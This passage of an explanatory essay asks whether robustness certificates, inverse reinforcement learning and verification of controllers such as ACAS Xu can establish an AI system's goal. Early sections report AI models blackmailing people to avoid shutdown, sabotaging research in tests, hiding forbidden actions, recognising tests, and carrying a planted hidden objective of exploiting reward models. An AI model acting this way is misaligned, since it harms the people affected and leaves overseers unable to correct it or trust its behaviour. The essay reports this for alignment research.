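Such a proof doesn't need a verifier if the agent always responds to the same text in the same way. If the instructions are 1,000 characters long and use a set of 100 possible characters, there are 99,000 variants that differ in exactly one character, and a computer can run the agent on all of them. About 4.9 billion variants differ in exactly two characters.

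Small changes to a prompt do affect how real models behave. In one of the tests in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude, a family of language models made by the AI company Anthropic, a fictional scenario in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A certificate that a decision not to sabotage the research would hold under every change of name would have ruled out such an effect in that scenario. But trials usually differ from real use in much more than a name or a single line.

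### How trained behaviour carries over

Whether a system behaves well outside the certified balls therefore depends on how its training generalises, which researchers must test experimentally. Results for current language models are mixed.

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios, for instance to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. As with the coin, good behaviour in the training situations did not determine what the model would do in a different kind of situation.

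Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in scenarios that closely resembled the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on test-like examples did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

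Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked better, though they looked quite unlike the tests. The researchers matched their best test result with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the broader audit. Good behaviour can therefore extend to situations very different from the training examples, and what the model learns from the examples seems to matter more than how closely they resemble the tests. But Kutasov and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios that their tests do not include.

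Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these problems, however, so the results give less evidence about a wrong goal that nobody has thought to test for.

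Training can also pass on behaviour that nobody can find in the examples. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits of Google's Gemini models, including a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. These models learn partly from answers written by another model, the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed the blackmail tendency, but leaving out the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the data pass the tendency on. Inspecting the training examples is therefore not a reliable way to predict what a model will do elsewhere.

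Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Tests are even less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's work on this ability in Claude Sonnet, in which researchers intervened directly on the model's internal activity. In January 2026, Anthropic made the scenarios in its auditing tool, Petri, more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests. It may also become harder to notice when a model has recognised a test. Lindsey reports that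 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The situations that matter most are also the hardest to test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could succeed in acting against its makers' wishes. Nobody can safely put an AI in such a situation to see what it does. A verifier only calculates outputs and never carries out an action, so it might seem to avoid the danger. Engineers could imitate a dangerous input, such as a message that appears to give the AI control of a company's servers, and certify the AI's response to it.

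But if the AI can tell the imitation from a real opportunity, the two inputs must differ, and the AI may respond to that difference. The certificate would rule this out only if the real input lay inside the ball around the imitation. To know that it did, the engineers would have to predict almost exactly what the AI would see during a real opportunity.

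## Whether certified conduct would identify a goal

Suppose someone solved the coverage problem by proving what a system does in every situation within some domain. The proof would be far stronger than any set of robustness certificates, but it would still not identify the system's goal. The reasons come from inverse reinforcement learning, which studies how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Many theorems in that field assume complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour, which the proof would provide.

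The theory describes an environment by its states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function R, which represents the goal, assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward on average.

### Many rewards for one policy

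Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found that there are a great many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for rewards that depend only on the state an agent arrives in. A policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

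Here P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π contains those under the policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy earns from each state. The condition therefore means that switching to another action never leads, on average, to a better state. If every state has the same reward, no state is better than any other, so the left side is always 0 and every policy is optimal.

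Less trivial rewards also fit the certified conduct. Suppose a robot can move freely between a kitchen, a hall and a laboratory, and someone proves that it always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Any reward function that is at least as high in the kitchen as in the other two rooms makes this policy optimal. The proof doesn't show where the robot would go if someone locked the kitchen.

Amin and Singh's answer is to lock the kitchen and observe which room the robot chooses. They set aside differences that could never affect behaviour, such as measuring reward in cents instead of dollars, so we can give the kitchen a reward of 1 and the laboratory 0. If the robot picks the hall over the laboratory when the kitchen is locked, the hall's reward is between 0 and 1. An experimenter can narrow this range by letting the robot either stay in the hall for good or go through a door and stay wherever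 it leads, which is the kitchen with probability p and otherwise the laboratory. An optimal robot takes the door whenever p is greater than the hall's reward. Each test can halve the remaining range, so ten tests locate the hall's reward to within 0.001.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any environment needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward. The exception is a constant reward, because an agent indifferent to everything could behave like any other agent.

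Behaviour can identify a goal in principle, but only under demanding conditions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent must observe everything, pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. The robot has to know, for instance, exactly how likely the door is to lead to the kitchen. A proof about its behaviour in one building with the kitchen unlocked doesn't cover the other environments the observer would need to design.

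### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Rewards can look very different and still recommend the same behaviour everywhere. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward for a step from state s to state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot can be at a charging dock or on a shop floor, and gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the floor. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, the dock's potential be 10, and the floor's potential be 0.

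| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the floor | 1 | 1 |
| Floor to dock | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | −1 |
| Dock to floor | 1 | −9 |

The optimal policy is still to go to the floor and stay there, even though the shaped rewards seem to favor the dock, giving the robot 9 for going there and taking away 9 for leaving. From the floor, staying forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving to the dock and staying there earns 9 at first and then loses 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0. From the dock, leaving at once and then staying on the floor earns −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, while staying at the dock forever earns −10.

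This works because each step along a path subtracts the potential that the previous step added, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every plan from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping does not change the optimal policy in any environment, and that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can change the optimal policy in some environment.

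Shaping does not threaten safety, because two optimal agents whose rewards differ only by shaping have the same best actions everywhere. One could reasonably say that they have the same goal. The dangerous differences in reward are those that change the best actions outside the certified domain but not within it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe such a difference. An agent that chooses between actions by their average reward does not respond to how the reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot reads a traffic report and then either crosses a road or takes a footbridge. Its reward could be either of these:

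| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses and forces a car to brake | 1 | 3 |
| Crosses without affecting a car | 1 | −1 |
| Takes the footbridge | 2 | 2 |
| Average for crossing if half of crossings force a car to brake | 1 | 1 |
| Average for crossing if 90% do | 1 | 2.6 |

If half of all crossings force a car to brake, the robot takes the footbridge with either reward, so a proof that it always does so holds for both. In heavier traffic, a robot with reward B starts crossing the road. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, then for any value one chooses, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly gives the action that value. The result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as they do here.

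They also show that an agent's mistakes can reveal more about its reward than perfect behaviour does. An optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much. In the common Boltzmann-rational model of imperfect choice, an action's probability is proportional to exp(βA), where A measures how good the action is and β measures how consistently the agent chooses well. If β is 1 and the agent picks the better of two actions 88% of the time, the difference in A is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If β is 2, the same behaviour implies a difference of only 1. The observer therefore has to know β to work out the difference, and even then can't distinguish the two rewards in the table.

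### Agents of unknown rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows nothing about how rational an agent is. They split the agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. They show that, for any policy π, every reward belongs to some pair that fits, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce π.

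The robot that always goes to the shop floor might want to be there and plan well, or it might want to stay away and always choose the worst action for that goal. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every action the same in every environment, so Amin and Singh's experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The reversed pair needs only a few extra instructions to flip two signs. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, together with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. A contrived programming language could make the correct pair the shortest, but these results hold for any language that can express a few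 basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Yet people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are plausible, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

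The argument concerns human behaviour and is less worrying for trained networks. Engineers know that training favoured policies that earned reward, so a network that skilfully defeats its own goal at every step would be very surprising. This knowledge makes the reversed explanation implausible, but it does not help to distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the right end of the level, because training rewarded both. It is also evidence about how the network was trained, which no proof about the network's behaviour contains.

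### Certificates for reward

Some certificates do concern reward. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies how much reward an agent will earn when an attacker disturbs its observations. The method adapts randomized smoothing by having the agent add noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before choosing an action. The attacker can respond to everything that has happened so far, but the total ℓ2 size of the disturbances must not exceed a budget B.

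Suppose the agent wins 95% of games without an attacker. On a normal curve, 95% corresponds to 1.64 standard deviations. The theorem subtracts B/σ from 1.64 and converts the result back into a probability. If B equals σ, the result is 0.64, so the agent still wins at least 74% of games against any attacker within the budget. As in other uses of randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

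A guarantee on average reward is closer to what users want than a proof that each action stays the same. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent can safely make a different move while the ball is far away. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents earned under attack. But Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantees did not scale to longer games, and their main results for Pong cover a version that ends after one point.

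In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) certify individual actions as well as total reward. In a deterministic environment, they calculate which actions a disturbance of a given size could make the agent take at each step, then follow every sequence of events that could result. For example, if a disturbance can switch the agent between two actions at three steps, there are eight sequences, and the lowest total reward among them is the guarantee.

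In all this work, people choose the reward. Kumar and colleagues also certified a car that has to drive up a hill, and removed the usual penalty for using fuel. Their guarantee would be the same for a car that reached the top just as reliably using ten times as much fuel. Similarly, on the coin-collecting agent's training levels, a certified chance of reaching the coin would also be a certified chance of reaching the right-hand end of the level.

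A recent extension lets the evaluator choose an attitude to risk too. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a lower bound on

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × total reward)),

where a negative β penalises uncertainty. With β = −0.1, a certain reward of 10 scores 10, but an even chance of 0 or 20 scores only about 5.7. The researchers chose β separately for training and for evaluation. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores than agents trained only to maximise average reward, even when the evaluation itself ignored risk. Too much caution in training eventually lowered the scores. A high certified score on one objective is therefore poor evidence that an agent's training used that objective, let alone that the agent pursues it.

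### When bounded behaviour is enough

Safety does not necessarily require knowing an AI's goal. People want to know the goal largely because it would help them predict what the AI will do. If a proof already establishes that the system does nothing harmful in any situation that can arise, they do not need the goal to predict whether it will cause harm. Skalse and colleagues similarly point out that an inferred reward often does not need to be unique, because every plausible candidate leads to the same outcome. Proposals to prove bounds on harm rely on the same reasoning.

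The argument succeeds in a closed domain. For example, a lift in a ten-floor building can be moving up, moving down or stopped, its doors can be open or closed, and any combination of ten call buttons may be lit. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 × 1,024 states, or about 61,000. A computer can check that the controller never opens the doors while the lift is moving. A controller that passes could not injure passengers that way, even if a malicious designer had trained it to. A short list of similar checks could cover the other ways a lift controller can cause harm.

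For a system like this, a proof about its behaviour is also better than knowledge of its goal, because a controller whose goal was to protect passengers might still open the doors at the wrong moment.

Unlike many systems, the lift has states and potential harms that engineers can list, and it can usually stop and wait for a technician if a sensor reports something not on the list. Stopping keeps it inside the domain the proof covers. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and a software agent may already have sent messages or changed files whose effects continue after someone switches it off.

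Once a system leaves the certified domain, its goal can make a difference to what it does. The delivery robot behaved the same under either of its two possible rewards until traffic increased, and then it went into the road under one of them. Someone who knew the robot's reward could have predicted this without a proof.

Knowing the goal may not be enough either, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show. They assume that an AI reliably pursues a known objective and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. In their example, it chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two different models of the disease fit everything it has seen. Some new patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level, and for them the models disagree:

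| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, and therefore cannot tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

But Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour in one environment can sometimes rule out decisions in another. In the example, 40% of the original patients already had healthy blood pressure, which is too few to rule out either treatment. Suppose instead that 90% had, and that for them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 never did. Then any model that fits the data gives treatment 1 an average advantage of at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 among patients on the second drug, so the AI will not choose treatment 0 for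 them. If treatment 0 is the unsafe option, this is a safety guarantee in a new environment. The guarantee requires that the new conditions were common in the old environment and that the observer already knows the objective.

### Evidence from inside the network

If behaviour alone is not enough to identify a goal, researchers can also examine how the network produces that behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines the two approaches, judging an agent's actions against what it appears to believe as well as against the facts. An agent that keeps walking away from the exit of a maze may have a different goal, or it may be wrong about where the exit is. Researchers can tell these explanations apart if they can read the agent's estimate of the exit's position from its internal activity.

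Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a goal that had been deliberately trained into a language model. The goal was to give whatever answers would be scored highly by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, even when users would not want those answers. The language model was trained on invented documents about flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it does not belong. Training directly rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws, and it also exploited others. The goal therefore predicted behaviour that a list of the trained habits would not have included.

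Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams' findings are much better evidence about a goal than any robustness certificate. But the researchers had planted the objective, and the training data contained documents describing the flaws. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

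Proof and inspection can also support each other. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that pick the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but with four places and 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. The researchers instead used an account of how the network works to write shorter proofs. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts gave tighter guarantees. Small irregularities in the weights, which the account did not explain, were a major obstacle because they added up and loosened the guarantees.

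The proofs still concern accuracy on a task that people chose, but the account of the network's workings could be evidence about a goal. Suppose every list in training had ended with its largest number. A network that copies the largest number and one that copies the last number would give the same answers on all of those lists, so the same proof of accuracy on them would hold for both. Someone who traced how the network selects a number could see whether the choice depends on size or position, even if they never thought to test a list with its largest number elsewhere.

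## Whether local certificates can be joined into a wider guarantee

Some networks have guarantees that cover far more than one ball, and most of these combine many local proofs. Researchers have found several ways to join the proofs, and the resulting guarantees differ greatly in what they establish. Each one relies on something that no robustness certificate contains.

### Why overlapping balls cannot cover everything

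The most direct plan is to certify enough overlapping balls to leave no gaps. This can work only if the classifier gives every input the same answer.

If every image had a certificate of some positive radius, however small, the network would have to give every image the same answer. Take any two images a and b, and gradually blend a into b. If the answer changed during the blend, there would be a point c where it first changed. Every blend before c would get the same answer as a, but c itself or blends immediately after it would get a different one. But c has a certificate, so all blends close enough to c, on both sides, get the same answer as c. This is a contradiction, so b must get the same answer as a. The argument works in any domain where a continuous path connects any two inputs.

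Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 20 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and each certificate covers a ball of radius 0.5. A chain of forty certified balls, each centred on the edge of the one before, would reach from the cat to the dog and prove that the classifier gives both the same label. If the classifier can tell them apart, no such chain can exist, because the label changes somewhere on the line between the two pictures. No image closer than 0.5 to that point can have a certificate of radius 0.5, so at least a twentieth of the line has no such certificate, however good the verifier is.

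Ten overlapping balls with the answer "cat" could connect two pictures of cats that are 5 apart and prove that the classifier gives that answer all the way between them. But a longer chain is more likely to include a picture that people would label differently, in which case it proves that the classifier is wrong about that picture.

### Networks that refuse to answer near a boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by letting a classifier abstain. Their classifier F has an extra output, ⊥, which means "no answer". They call F globally robust at ε if, for all inputs x1 and x2,

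‖x1 − x2‖ ≤ ε implies F(x1) = F(x2), or F(x1) = ⊥, or F(x2) = ⊥.

Two inputs that close together can never get two different real answers.

To build such a classifier, they add a score for ⊥ to an ordinary network. Let yⱼ be the highest of the ordinary scores, and let Kᵢ be a Lipschitz bound on the score of class i. The score for ⊥ is the largest value, over all the other classes i, of

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

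The score for ⊥ is how high a rival could get, relative to the winner, if an input change of size ε raised the rival's score and lowered the winner's as much as possible. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3, and both have a Lipschitz bound of 2. At ε = 0.4, the score for ⊥ is 3 + (2 + 2) × 0.4 = 4.6, which is below 5, so the network gives its answer. At ε = 0.6, the score for ⊥ is 5.4, which is above 5, so the network abstains.

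Every answer such a network gives has a certificate of radius ε. Inputs with different answers must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would lie in both certified balls and have to receive both answers. A band of abstentions at least 2ε wide therefore separates any two classes. During training, Leino and colleagues treated abstention (⊥) as a wrong answer for every example, which pushed these bands away from the training images. On MNIST, their network gave 63% of the test digits a correct, certified answer at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

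This guarantee holds for every possible input, but it only concerns the distance between inputs that get different answers. A network that always abstains satisfies it, and so does one that gives every input the same answer. Someone also has to decide what happens when the network abstains. A person can check a photograph that the network declines to classify, but a drone in flight needs a safe default action.

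Some abstentions serve no purpose. If a photograph could show either a leopard or a jaguar, mistaking one for the other may do no harm. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) lets a network answer with a small set of classes, such as "leopard or jaguar", and certifies that the set stays the same. People can list which classes may appear together, such as highways and pastures in satellite images. The network then has to separate only the classes that may not appear together. This brings the certificate closer to what users care about, because it includes a human judgement about which mistakes matter.

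Katz and colleagues proposed a global property that needs no abstentions. They compared two copies of a network on any two inputs within a distance δ, and tried to prove that no output score differs by more than a set amount. The scores can still change gradually, so the network can tell a cat from a dog. But the permitted changes add up. If each step of length δ allows a change of 0.1, forty steps allow a change of 4. Katz and colleagues could prove the property only for small networks, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that global verifiers still cannot handle networks as large as local ones can.

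### Covering the inputs of an aircraft controller

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can instead cover large regions, and the required answer can vary from one region to another. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose prototype Katz and colleagues verified. When the system detects another aircraft, called the intruder, it advises either "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

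Engineers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for the onboard computers. The 45 networks that replaced it take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

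| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| In one kind of encounter with the intruder straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
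| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Unlike robustness certificates, these statements include what people decided the advice should be. A network that always output "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust, but it would violate the property about an intruder straight ahead.

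People also had to interpret the failures, because a verifier can find violations but cannot determine whether the network or the specification is at fault. The researchers decided that the 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the specification was too strict. The violation in the last row was a real fault, since the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

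The right advice can change within the region being certified. MathWorks' exercise *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* considers an intruder 15,000 feet away, directly to the left. The network advises "weak right", and a verifier proves that this advice stays the same if either aircraft's speed changes by up to 3%. At 8%, a quick method is inconclusive, but a more precise one succeeds. At 25%, a search finds a case in which the network switches to "clear of conflict", which is correct because a much slower intruder poses no threat. A certificate covering all changes up to 25% would have proved that the network gives unnecessary advice in such cases.

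Local certificates can also serve as parts of a larger proof. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports that a verifier proved the network safe in 177 regions of ACAS Xu inputs, though in 52 of them it ruled out only particular wrong answers. One result guarantees that the network outputs "clear of conflict" for every input within 0.28 of a given point. The paper treats such results as contracts. A separate program that checks the whole aircraft system can use a contract whenever the input lies in its region, without analysing the network again. Outside these regions, the larger proof has to allow for any advice the network might give.

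### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls properties like those in the table "only sanity checks". Each property concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision can result from a sequence of advice. To rule out collisions, a proof has to include how the aircraft move.

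Local certificates can be joined into a wider guarantee using an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The water-tank levels from 2 to 8 formed one. If an invariant set contains no unsafe states, checking a single step from each of its states proves safety for all time.

A Lyapunov function can prove something stronger, that the system settles at a target. It assigns each state a number V, which is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. In one common form, the proof has to show that every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ:

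V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(current state).

If κ is 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

The condition has to hold at every state in the region, because one bad state can ruin the result. Suppose a network keeps a drone at a fixed height. If the drone is e metres too high, its error one second later is

e − 0.5 × n(e),

where n(e) is the network's correction. The network has learned n(e) = e almost everywhere, which halves the error each second. But between 0.34 and 0.36 the correction dips, and n(0.35) is 0. An engineer who tests single steps from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1 metre will see the error halve every time. Yet a drone that starts 0.7 metres too high reaches 0.35 after one second and stays there.

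Verifiers avoid this problem by bounding whole boxes of states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to combine the network, the physics and V into a single formula and bound it over a box B. With branch and bound, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces of B at once. For every state in B, the verifier has to prove that at least one of these holds:

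- V is at least some limit ρ, so the state lies outside the region that the guarantee covers.
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in B.

Suppose the system starts in B with V below ρ. The first condition is false, so the second must be true. The next state is therefore also in B, with a smaller V, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

### What proofs about aircraft encounters found

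Julian and Kochenderfer applied this kind of induction to simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. One of these systems uses 40 networks to give turning advice. They divided the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells and used a verifier to find which advice the networks could give in each. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. A program then computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The set never included a near collision, so none can happen at any later time. The proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet, about twice the 500 feet that counts as a near collision.

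The proof assumed that the aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and that both followed exact turn rates. When the researchers let the turn rates vary slightly, the proof failed. With networks retrained to give more frequent warnings, it held for variations of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also failed when the estimated position could be wrong by 5%, and when the intruder was as fast as the aircraft. These failures do not show that the two aircraft would collide, because the method overestimates the range of positions they can reach.

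In a similar system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the guarantee depended on how quickly the pilot was assumed to respond. With a three-second delay, the analysis could no longer rule out a near collision, even though the network's outputs were the same. The network could issue an instruction to descend and then reverse it while the pilot was still following an older instruction to climb. A rule against repeated reversals restored the guarantee.

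In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the full 45-network prototype. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from every possible near collision to check whether any could develop from a distant encounter. To make this manageable, they rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before running the networks. When the rounded system failed, they replayed the encounter without rounding.

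In less than a minute, they found encounters in which the original networks led to near collisions. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network's advice turned it back. Verifiers had proved many properties of such networks, and Ladner and colleagues list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that verifiers still compete on. But a network can satisfy reasonable rules about single pieces of advice and still give advice that leads an aircraft into danger.

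Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They also found that the system with the original networks could produce a near collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

Another approach is to prove which actions are safe in each state, then use a verifier to check that the network always outputs one of them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this method to vertical collision avoidance for aircraft and gets guarantees that have no time limit. The verifier does not have to analyse the aircraft's motion along with the network, but the first proof still depends on an accurate model of that motion.

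### Proofs for newer controllers

Most of the recent proofs concern small simulated machines. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) gives what it calls the first formal certificate for a neural controller that balances a pendulum while observing only its angle. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi and Li (2024) made controllers easier to verify by splitting up the most difficult regions during training, and the resulting guarantees covered larger sets of starting states.

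A regulator usually has to assess a finished controller and cannot retrain it. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for invariant sets of 45 finished controllers for pendulums, poles balanced on carts, and simulated aircraft that move in a vertical plane. An invariant set usually has an irregular shape, but verifiers work with boxes, so the researchers trained a second, reversible network that transformed the states to make the set a box, which α,β-CROWN could check. They found a proven invariant set for every controller. An adapted version of an earlier method, which normally adjusts the controller during the search, found none.

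The sets for pendulums and carts had between 3.7% and 150% of the volume that experts had asked for. The sets for the aircraft, which have six state variables, had at most 0.025%. The guarantee applies only if an aircraft starts inside its set, so an operator would need some other way to get it there.

Lyapunov proofs come closer than any other certificate to showing what a system steers toward. If a proof covers every state in a region, the controller will bring the pendulum upright from any state in that region. But engineers choose the target before the proof begins, and the same proof can be consistent with a different goal, as a proof about the coin-collecting agent would be on its training levels.

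### What random samples can add

When no proof can cover the whole domain, one can draw inputs at random and use statistics. If a system fails on a proportion p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 10,000 and p = 0.03%, the chance of seeing no failures is just under 5%. So 10,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. In general, when no test fails, the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

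The same limit applies if each test is an attempt to certify a randomly chosen photograph.

A rate of 0.03% still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would require about three billion tests without a failure. As with certificates for test images, the result applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests, not to inputs an attacker chooses.

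The aircraft networks show how much a large sample can miss. Bak and Tran ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch contained only 0.07 near collisions on average, so most batches had none. After such a batch, a tester could correctly conclude that fewer than 2 in a million random encounters end in a near collision, but not that there are no dangerous encounters. Across 150 million of these simulations, the fastest aircraft in a near collision was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found the case at 964 feet per second.

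A low failure rate may be enough when failures are random and have limited consequences. It is much less reassuring when the failures have a common cause, because the same situation can then arise in many copies of a system at once.

### An argument that no certificate is possible

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that these limitations are unavoidable. The paper assumes that someone has defined a mathematical score for how well a system is aligned, and considers three properties that a verifier might have:

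- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

According to Agarwal, if alignment concerns every possible input, a verifier can have any two of these properties but never all three. Agarwal offers two theorems in support.

The first relies on known results about computation. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a sound and complete verifier cannot always be fast unless P = NP. For systems that can run any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal acknowledges that this part does not apply to deployed language models, because these have limited memory and precision.

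The other theorem concerns the limited evidence available to a fast verifier, which can run a system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal argues that an aligned and a misaligned system might give the same outputs on all of them, so a sound verifier has to reject both and is therefore incomplete.

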